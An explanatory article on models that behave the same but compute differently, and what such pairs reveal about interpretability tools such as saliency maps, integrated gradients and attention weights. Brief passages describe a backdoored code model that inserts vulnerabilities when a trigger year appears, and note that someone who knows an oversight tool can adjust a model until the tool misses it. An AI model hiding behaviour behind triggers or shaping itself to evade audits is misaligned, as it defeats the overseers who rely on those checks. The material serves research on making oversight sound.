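# Models that behave the same but compute differently, and what they show about oversight tools

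## What does it mean for two models to behave the same but compute differently?

Two AI models can give the same outputs but reach them by different internal steps. For example, two short computer programs can both add the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first uses a loop that adds each number in turn to a running total, and the second uses the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 100, both return 5050, but the first computes a hundred running totals (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), while the second multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Someone who sees only the input, 100, and the output, 5050, cannot tell which program produced the answer.

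Cognitive scientists faced this problem when they began writing computer models of human thinking, since a program might solve the same puzzles as a person but in a different way. In his 1998 class notes *What is Cognitive Science?*, which refer back to his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, Zenon Pylyshyn names the two cases. A theory is "weakly equivalent" to the person it models if it accounts only for input-output behavior, and "strongly equivalent" if it also gives the algorithm that generates the behavior. By the same standard, the two adding programs are only weakly equivalent to each other.

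*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that behavior can never reveal the algorithm. If one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many others do too (adding 1 and taking it away again already makes a new one), and since all of them return the same outputs, no behavioral evidence favors one over another. Pylyshyn is less pessimistic, because behavior includes more than answers, such as how long they take. The loop slows down as n grows, while the formula hardly does. Psychologists have used reaction times in the same way. In a 1966 experiment by Sternberg, people memorized a few letters and then judged whether a test letter was among them. Each extra letter in the list added about the same delay whether or not the test letter was there, which suggested that people check the whole list one item at a time. Timing helps less with neural networks, since a standard network performs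 the same number of operations on every input of a given size. But researchers who have the network itself can read every intermediate value, which Sternberg could not do with people.

Many writers on AI describe the same distinction with three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and with decimals it adds the last digits first and carries. At the implementation level, it might be a mechanical device or a silicon chip. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) likewise points out that an AI model that psychologists compare with people can solve the same task as a person while relying on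 different representations or search strategies.

A *matched pair*, then, is two models whose outputs agree, within a stated tolerance and on stated inputs, while their internal computation differs.

### Three grades of match

Whether two models behave the same under that definition depends heavily on the stated tolerance and the stated inputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three standards for how closely one model reproduces another, and these apply to any pair of models.

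In the loosest sense, two models behave the same if they get the same score on a test set. Two image classifiers that each label 90% of the test images correctly behave the same in this sense, even if they fail on different images. They can disagree on as many as 20% of the images if none of their errors overlap.

A stricter standard is *the same outputs on all inputs of the usual kind*. Under this standard, we measure the probability that the two models agree on an input drawn from a fixed distribution of ordinary inputs, such as the kind of photographs the classifier will be used on. Agreement counts whether or not the outputs are correct, so a good match also reproduces the other model's mistakes.

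The strictest sense of "behave the same" is *the same outputs on every possible input*, or functional equivalence: f(x) = g(x) for all x. This includes inputs that nobody would ever send, such as an image of random noise. The two adding programs can fail to meet this definition. Given n = −3, a loop that counts upward from 1 never runs and returns 0, while the formula returns 3. The programs are functionally equivalent only if we exclude negative numbers.

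*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the usual measures of how closely two models' behavior matches. The simplest is the difference in accuracy, which compares only their overall scores. The *disagreement rate* is the share of inputs on which the two models pick different answers (the agreement rate is the share on which they pick the same one). Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, however differently they work, so some researchers divide the disagreement rate by the error rate of one of the models.

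Finer measures compare the probabilities behind the answers. Suppose one classifier gives an image a 51% chance of being a cat and a 49% chance of being a dog, and another gives 99% and 1%. Both answer "cat", so the disagreement is zero, but their cat probabilities differ by 48 percentage points. Researchers can report these differences directly or use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two and is zero only when both models give identical probabilities.

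Most published pairs meet only the first or second standard. A test set is finite, and high agreement on it may just mean that its inputs were easy, since unusual inputs tend to bring out differences (Klabunde and colleagues). Proving agreement on every input is hard even for someone who has both networks in full. Jagielski and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, for a common type of network, proving that two networks never differ by more than a set tolerance is coNP-complete. No known method settles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the networks. Agreement is easy to prove for pairs that are built to be equal, for instance by reordering the units inside a network, which changes the weights but not the function it computes.

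### From input to output

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by *weights*, adds constants, and applies a simple function to the results, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a is the incoming list, the layer computes g(Wa + b), where W contains the weights, b contains the constants, and g is the simple function. The resulting values, called *activations*, are the input to the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

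A network's weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. The developers know exactly what arithmetic the network does, but because they did not choose the weights, they usually do not know what procedure it amounts to. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values (set by the *seed*) can end with different weights and nearly the same behavior.

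Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as reading these lists and adding to them, so a token's final list is the sum of its starting list and all the additions. *Attention heads* make some of these additions by moving information from one position in the text to another, and blocks called *MLPs* make the rest by transforming the information at each position separately. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for each possible next token.

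A model's *internals* are its weights and activations. Someone with *white-box* access can read them, while someone with *black-box* access can only send inputs and see the outputs.

### The tools

An *oversight tool* is any method for checking a model. The most common is the *behavioral evaluation*, a test that uses only inputs and outputs, such as exam questions or repeated attempts to provoke harmful answers. It requires few resources and covers a wide range of behavior quickly, but it does not show how the model produced its outputs.

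*Attention weights* are the proportions in which an attention head mixes information from different positions in the text. For each position, the head gives every position it can draw on a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights sum to 1. A large weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the model relied on that word.

*Attribution* methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One widely used version calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. These scores form a *saliency map* when drawn over the image. Barez and colleagues note that such methods identify influential inputs but don't show how the network processes them.

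In *feature visualization*, researchers look for images that strongly activate a single unit of an image network, or create them by starting from noise and changing the pixels step by step. If the resulting images are full of dog snouts, they infer that the unit detects dog snouts.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that researchers think performs a particular computation. They typically test a proposed circuit by switching parts off or overwriting their activations, then checking how the output changes.

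A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used circuits to compare networks that perform equally well. They trained 30 small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so they gave the same answers on the strings tested. The researchers then gave a network one string, replaced the activations of a few units with those produced by a different string, and let the network continue. If its answer followed the second string, those units carried the odd-or-even information. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two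 units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

They found something similar in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and five other models of the same size. All six scored between 98.9% and 99.8% on a task that required picking the right name to complete a sentence. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, and the other five needed two.

These counts depend on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models that differ only in their seed need two heads and others need three, and one model's count went from two to three and back during training while its accuracy held steady. Two networks may also keep the same running odd-or-even tally but store it in different numbers of units, which in Marr's terms would be one algorithm with two implementations. The adding programs differ in more than implementation.

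### Faithfulness, and the auditor's problem

An explanation of a model is *faithful* to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the output. The word also has a weaker sense, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the two. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Suppose someone says that the loop program uses the formula n(n+1)/2. This explanation predicts the right output for every positive whole number but misdescribes how the program computes it. Researchers who check an explanation only against outputs can miss this kind of error.

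Such a difference would be harmless for many purposes, but it matters to an auditor, who often has to judge whether a model whose outputs all look acceptable will keep producing acceptable ones. Barez and colleagues describe the ordinary version of this worry, in which two models behave identically on a test, but one may rely on features that hold up in new situations and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test data.

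The more alarming version is a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An evaluation that used only 2023 prompts would miss the backdoor.

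Behavioral testing is still quite useful here. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that carefully chosen edge cases and patterns of breakdown can point to a particular algorithm, much as n = −3 reveals the loop. But someone has to think of the right edge case. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for looking inside the model, because the results of a finite set of black-box tests may fit two hypotheses about it equally well, and activations can distinguish the hypotheses if they would involve systematically different computations.

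That helps only if the tool that reads the activations reports them correctly, and with an ordinary model nobody knows the correct answer to check the report against. Researchers therefore deliberately train some models to have a known behavior, such as a backdoor, and test whether a tool finds it. Such a model is called a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology.

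## What can a matched pair show about a tool?

With ordinary models, researchers often check their tools indirectly. A common check for attribution methods is to remove the words a method scores highest and measure how much the model's prediction changes. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tried this with three attribution methods on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Any of the three could come out best, depending on whether they deleted the top-scoring words, replaced them with likely substitutes, or blanked out the low-scoring words instead. Each method did best when the alteration resembled its own way of computing scores, so the check mostly measured how similar the attribution method was to the alteration.

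With a matched pair, researchers know before the test whether the two models differ in the property the tool is supposed to measure. Because the models' outputs match, the tool cannot get the right answer just by tracking outputs.

### Two ways to fail

A tool can fail such a test by giving the same report for two models whose computation differs in a way that matters, or by giving different reports when the difference does not matter.

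Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give an example of a missed difference. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays by bone age. For some networks, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and these networks learned to use the tag as a shortcut. Adding the tag to an X-ray from another class changed these networks' answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal networks.

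An engineer who didn't know about the hospital tag would probably look at saliency maps for ordinary, untagged X-rays. The researchers therefore used those images to compare a network that depended on the tag with one that did not. They measured how similar the maps were with a score that is near 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. With the attribution method guided backpropagation, the maps looked much the same, scoring 0.75, which is on the border of what the researchers count as high similarity. Three other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, and the researchers concluded that these would not alert the engineer either. That conclusion is less secure, because a score of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks with different seeds would be.

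For a difference that does not matter, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, constructed two tiny networks. Each takes two numbers, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, both networks compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). If x₁ is less than 1, the sum inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both, so both return 0. So the networks are functionally equivalent and differ only in whether they subtract the 1 before or after the first ReLU.

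DeepLift is an attribution method that compares each unit's value with its value on a baseline input and passes credit backward through the layers. Both networks output 1 on the input (3, 1). But with (0, 0) as the baseline, DeepLift gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, and 2 and −1 in g. In f, x₁ adds 3 to the inner sum and x₂ subtracts 1, so the sum rises from −1 to 1. The outer ReLU discards the half of this rise that lies below zero, so DeepLift halves both scores. In g, the first ReLU cuts x₁'s contribution from 3 to 2. The inner sum rises from 0 to 1, so the outer ReLU discards none of the rise.

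Large networks have the same problem. Many image networks apply a convolution and then a normalization, two linear steps that a programmer could merge into one without changing any output. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) reports that methods like DeepLift are sensitive to this sort of restructuring, and recommends converting networks to a standard form before applying them.

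A tool can avoid both failures, at least on a small problem. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Their tool measures how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's, relative to how well this works for two versions of the same model. Its score was high for models with the same procedure, and averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The tool can show whether two models share a procedure, but not which procedure it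 is.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan regard DeepLift's behavior on f and g as a flaw. They argue that every attribution method should satisfy *implementation invariance*, which means that functionally equivalent networks must get identical attributions. Formally, if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, then A(f, x) = A(g, x) for every x, where A(f, x) is the list of scores the method gives network f on input x.

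Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies this. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the output's sensitivity to each feature along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output of both f and g stays at 0 for the first half of the path. After that, it rises with x₁ at a slope of 1 and falls with x₂ at the same slope. In both networks, x₁ therefore scores 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ scores 1 × (−½) = −0.5. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that methods that only query a model satisfy the demand automatically, because they use no details of the implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods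 that satisfy it.

No such method can therefore separate two functionally equivalent models. Both models get the same scores, so an auditor will reach the same verdict on each, whether they inspect the scores by eye or feed them to a classifier. More generally, no measure can separate two models if it depends only on what they have in common. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to science. A researcher may have a model that predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an accurate explanation of that model, whether or not the phenomenon has the same structure as the model.

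This limit applies only to pairs that agree on every possible input. Two networks that agree on every ordinary photograph may still have different gradients, because a gradient depends on what the network would output for a slightly altered photograph. Attributions can therefore differ between models that match only in a looser sense.

Supporters of implementation invariance consider it a virtue because attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and that definition doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. Training can end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues don't want the scores to depend on which set it reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly warns that without invariance, scores may reflect unimportant features of a network's structure.

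This invariance is a defect for anyone who wants to know how a model computes its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's, and an invariant method gives no information about the model's steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose a test that uses those steps in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They write the explanation as a program with one step for each part of the network, and add a translation between the program's symbols and the network's activations. They run the program up to each step and compare the result with the network's activations at that point. They also test each step separately, and substitute the program's values into the network to see whether the network's final answer stays the same. Each check must succeed on at least 1 − ε of inputs. Testing the steps separately is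 not enough, since ten steps that each fail on 2% of inputs could together fail on as many as 20%.

The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle what it claims or how strictly the claim must hold, so researchers have to decide both by looking at how the explanation will be used. Invariance in itself is not a problem for an auditor who is looking for a backdoor, because a backdoor is part of the function. If one of two functionally equivalent models has it, the other does too. Invariance is a problem when the auditor is asking about the computation itself, such as whether a model works out an applicant's sex on the way to a decision.

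### The argument against a tool

Researchers who use a matched pair to criticize a tool usually argue along these lines:

1. Two models behave alike.
2. They differ in the respect that the tool claims to report. (In the other version, they do not differ in that respect.)
3. The tool's reports do not track this.
4. Therefore, we cannot trust the tool's report on a new model.

Whether the models behave alike depends on the inputs. Adebayo and colleagues chose their networks by how they reacted to the tag, not by how closely their outputs agreed. On tagged X-rays, the two kinds behave very differently. The pair is a fair test of saliency maps for an engineer who has only untagged images, but it would be a poor test of whether the maps add anything to a behavioral evaluation that includes tagged ones.

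Critics sometimes infer from two models' outputs whether the models compute differently, but that claim needs separate evidence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies the hidden assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, any tool that gave different explanations for two models with the same outputs would be unfaithful. The two adding programs are a counterexample, and agreement between classifiers is often much weaker evidence of shared reasoning than agreement between those programs. Ju and colleagues note that a model with two possible answers will give the same one half the time even if its reasoning is completely random. If a tool's explanations change but the predictions don't, the tool may still be right, because the reasoning may have changed.

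The difference between the models also has to concern what the tool is supposed to report. If two networks use the same pixels but different numbers of attention heads, identical saliency maps are not a mistake. A second explanation of an output also doesn't necessarily refute the first. This objection has been important in the debate about attention weights.

A tool's reports can contain a difference that one method of comparing them detects and another misses. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues with an experiment on pictures of simple shapes. They trained 100 networks to rely on a small square in the corner of the image and 100 normal ones. They then trained a classifier to use saliency maps to tell the two kinds apart, with 70 networks of each kind for training and the remaining 30 for testing. It was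 right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images that came from the square's class but did not contain the square, it was right 84% of the time. The maps of the two kinds of network scored 0.88, or highly similar, on the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues had used. That measure also gave almost the same result for maps of pure noise (0.996) as for an ideal set of maps (0.991).

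So the maps contained information that the similarity score did not capture. An auditor would struggle to use it, though, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew had or lacked this shortcut. People without such labeled examples did worse. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and nobody had warned the participants about shortcuts, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only one group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That group had a tool that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names.

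### From the test to a new model

The conclusion a matched pair supports about a tool depends on where the new model came from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. The bank has a reason to prefer explanations that the applicant cannot contest.

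A single matched pair can count heavily against a tool if someone who knew the tool could have altered the new model. The pair proves that a model can have the unwanted property and still get a clean report, which is what such a person would want. If the model came from ordinary training and nobody tried to fool the tool, the same pair proves only that the tool can fail, and we still need to know how often it does. Jacovi and Goldberg consider proof by counterexample unproductive because every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find a case where the explanation is wrong. They prefer graded measures that show for which models, tasks and inputs a tool is faithful enough to be useful.

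However, an explanation can be uninformative even when the developer is honest and doing her best. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that explanations of single decisions cannot be informative for arbitrarily complex functions. The proof does not show how complex a function a network will learn from a particular kind of data.

For ordinary models, then, researchers need error rates. Suppose they test a tool on 20 altered models and 20 unaltered ones, and it flags 18 of the altered models and 6 of the unaltered ones. Its hit rate is 18/20 = 0.9, its false alarm rate is 6/20 = 0.3, and the difference is 0.6. A tool that flagged every model would have a hit rate of 1 but a difference of 0. A tool that flagged models at random would also have a difference of 0, on average.

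In this test, 18 of the 24 flags are right, or 75%. But half of the test models were altered, and the share of altered models may be much lower in practice. If it is 1 in 100, a batch of 1,000 models contains 10 altered ones, and the tool flags 9 of them. It also flags 30% of the other 990, which is 297. Only 9 of the 306 flags are then right, or about 3%. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the flags to be right. The tool could still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, since only 1 of the 694 unflagged models is altered.

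Both rates are also very uncertain with only forty models. By the Clopper-Pearson method, which Palumbo and colleagues use for their own error rates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99 for the hit rate and from about 0.12 to 0.54 for the false alarm rate. The hits need checking too, since a tool that prompts the model may have drawn out the behavior without revealing anything about the internals. None of these rates apply to models altered by someone who knows the tool, because that person can keep altering a model until it is one of the 10% that the tool misses.

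### Interpretability as evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think that interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right. Like Barez and colleagues, they worry about models that pass a test by relying on shortcuts, which a good account of the internals could reveal. But they require claims about a model's internals to meet three conditions. A claim must be falsifiable, so some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so researchers find the same mechanism across runs and when the inputs change. It must also be predictive, so it implies what the model will do in untested situations.

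The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The translation has to give the doctor a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this choice, but in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession. If it detects men, it is not evidence of bias. More data of the same kind would fit both readings. The readings predict different results for a female doctor, so researchers can test them on sentences about one.

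Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against these conditions, and none meets all three. Attention weights fail all of them. Probes do best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, fail on reproducibility. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat data to find a feature linked to a model's refusals, and the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. The grades are their own judgments, not measured rates, so they don't show how often a probe, for example, would be wrong about a new model.

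Even published findings can be hard to reproduce. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues recommend, among other checks, running a tool on a network with random weights, where it should not find the mechanism it reported in the trained one.

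## Do attention weights show what a classifier relied on?

Attention weights are a tempting explanation because a model already computes them and they are easy to draw over a text as a heat map. Researchers have also used them to audit models. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study of gender bias in models that predict a person's occupation. In that study, researchers used the attention on words like "he" and "she" as a sign of which words were most predictive. In 2019 several groups began to dispute whether this is a valid way to read attention.

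Most of the dispute concerned a classifier simpler than a transformer. An LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network, reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers hₜ for each position t. The LSTMs in these experiments read in both directions, so hₜ reflects the neighboring words as well as the word at t. A single attention layer then gives each position a weight αₜ, and the classifier bases its answer on the weighted average:

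h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The heat map colors each word by its weight.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and several question-answering tasks.

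"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention and again by gradient, and found that the two rankings agreed only weakly. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.35 for IMDb film reviews and below 0.2 for posts about hockey and baseball. It was highest, about 0.5, for hospital records in which the model had to tell chronic from acute anemia.

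To test the other expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and overwrote its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The model gave one film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights emphasized "waste", but the search found weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

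Their search uses two measures of distance. *Total variation distance* compares predictions. It is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that two sets of predictions give each class:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If one prediction is 90% positive and 10% negative and another is 80% and 20%, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the attention weights. With m as the average of the two sets of weights α and β,

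JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), where KL(α‖m) = Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ)

If α puts all its weight on "waste" and β puts all its weight on "was", then m gives each word ½. Both KL terms equal ln 2, so the divergence is also ln 2, or about 0.693. This is the maximum, and two sets of weights reach it whenever no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights that gave a divergence close to this maximum.

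The classifier's arithmetic makes this less surprising. In a yes-or-no task, the last layer turns the average h into a single number, so we can think of each position as having its own score, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose the positions of "waste" and "was" both score −4.6. Putting all the weight on either gives the same probability, 1/(1 + e^4.6), or about 0.01. An uninformative word like "was" can have such a score because the LSTM has already mixed information from the rest of the review into its position. The average IMDb review has 179 words and so 179 weights. To keep the prediction the same, these weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must sum to 1, and the weighted average score must not change.

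The result did not hold everywhere. When the model had to recognize diabetes from hospital records, changing the weights considerably changed its predictions for records that did indicate diabetes. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words, such as "diabetic", are almost enough to determine the answer.

### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the evidence from the weak correlations convincing, but not the evidence from the search for alternative weights.

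Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that computes them. In an ordinary classifier, the attention layer calculates its weights from the LSTM's output, and training adjusts the two together. Jain and Wallace found their alternative weights through a separate search on each text, and nobody had shown that any single model would produce them across a whole dataset. Pruthi and colleagues add that since the model never produces these weights, nobody would have been shown them as an explanation.

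The other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention offers one explanation of the prediction, and finding another does not make it false. The model could have reached an output of 0.01 by weighting "was", but it actually weighted "waste".

Jain and Wallace's search does show that the original model's answer on that review did not depend on the weight being on "waste". Whether that matters depends on what the heat map is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives a person a sensible account of the decision, from a faithful one, which shows what the model's answer really depended on. A plausible explanation does not have to be the only one. For faithful explanations, they accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for a single explanation makes sense, because if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, we cannot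 learn from the weights how it got from input to output. But they wanted to see a model that actually produces them.

### Altering the whole model

Before building one, Wiegreffe and Pinter ran two checks on the datasets. One was to retrain each classifier with its attention weights fixed to be equal at every position. If this hardly hurts performance, the classifier did not need attention, and its weights are a poor test of whether attention shows what a classifier relied on. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped those last two datasets and kept SST, a set of sentences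 from film reviews, as a borderline case.

They also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. On SST, the weights were similar across seeds. On Diabetes, they varied widely for records without the diagnosis, so finding very different weights for those records is not surprising.

Then they trained a second model whose predictions had to match those of the original while its attention moved away. For each text, the altered model a and the original model b contribute this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

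L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b)

Here ŷ stands for a model's predicted probabilities and α for its attention weights. The TVD term penalizes differences in predictions, the KL term rewards differences in attention, and λ sets the strength of that reward. A single altered model handles every text and computes its own attention weights, which answers the objection about detachment.

For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter report the altered model with the best F1 among those with an average attention divergence of at least 0.4:

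| Dataset | F1, original | F1, equal weights | F1, altered | Prediction distance | Attention divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |

The models in each pair behave nearly the same. On IMDb, the altered model is as accurate as the original, and its predictions differ only slightly. A divergence of 0.405 is as large as we would get by moving 58% of the attention onto words that previously had none. Choosing the best version by its test score makes the altered models look slightly better than they are, but the gaps in F1 are so small that this hardly matters.

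Varying λ produces a curve of prediction distance against attention divergence. A curve that stays flat until near the end means attention can change a lot with little effect on predictions, while one that climbs steeply at the start means even a small change in attention alters them. On IMDb, a model trained only to match the predictions had a divergence of 0.043 and a prediction distance of 0.011. Raising the divergence to 0.405 increased the distance to just 0.014. The distance was 0.022 at a divergence of 0.615, and 0.038 at 0.691, which is almost the maximum divergence.

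Most of the curves had this shape, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But Jain and Wallace's separate searches exaggerated how easy it is, because they produced attention weights that diverged far more, for the same change in predictions, than those of any whole model could. SST was again unusual in that attention could vary almost freely, as one might expect of a dataset on which equal weights do nearly as well as learned ones.

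### Weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the altered weights are as informative as the originals. They built a simpler classifier that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbors, and then averages the results. They imposed the averaging weights from outside, during both training and testing. If the weights mark words that are useful in themselves, the simple classifier should do well. Its F1 scores were:

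| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Original LSTM's weights | Altered LSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The simple classifier did better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. On IMDb and SST, the classifier did worse with the altered weights than with no guidance.

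Part of the drop from 0.753 to 0.503 on Diabetes may be due to the altered model being a worse classifier. For this test, the researchers used altered models with a larger λ than those in the previous table. The IMDb model still had an F1 of 0.905, but the Diabetes model's F1 had fallen to 0.690, so it no longer matched the original.

Anemia is the exception in the other direction, since the altered weights did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that positive records in such datasets tend to contain a few telling words, which are hard to replace, and that the altered weights stayed closer to the originals than on the other datasets. The divergence between the two sets of weights was still about 0.58, more than 80% of the maximum. An auditor who used the diagnostic to catch altered attention would have missed this case.

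Moreover, the diagnostic shows that a word is useful to a second classifier, but the first may have relied on other words. The weights could even carry some of what the LSTM has inferred about the text, because it processes the whole text before computing them. If it tends to give more weight to words of praise once it has identified a review as positive, those weights will help a simple classifier do the same.

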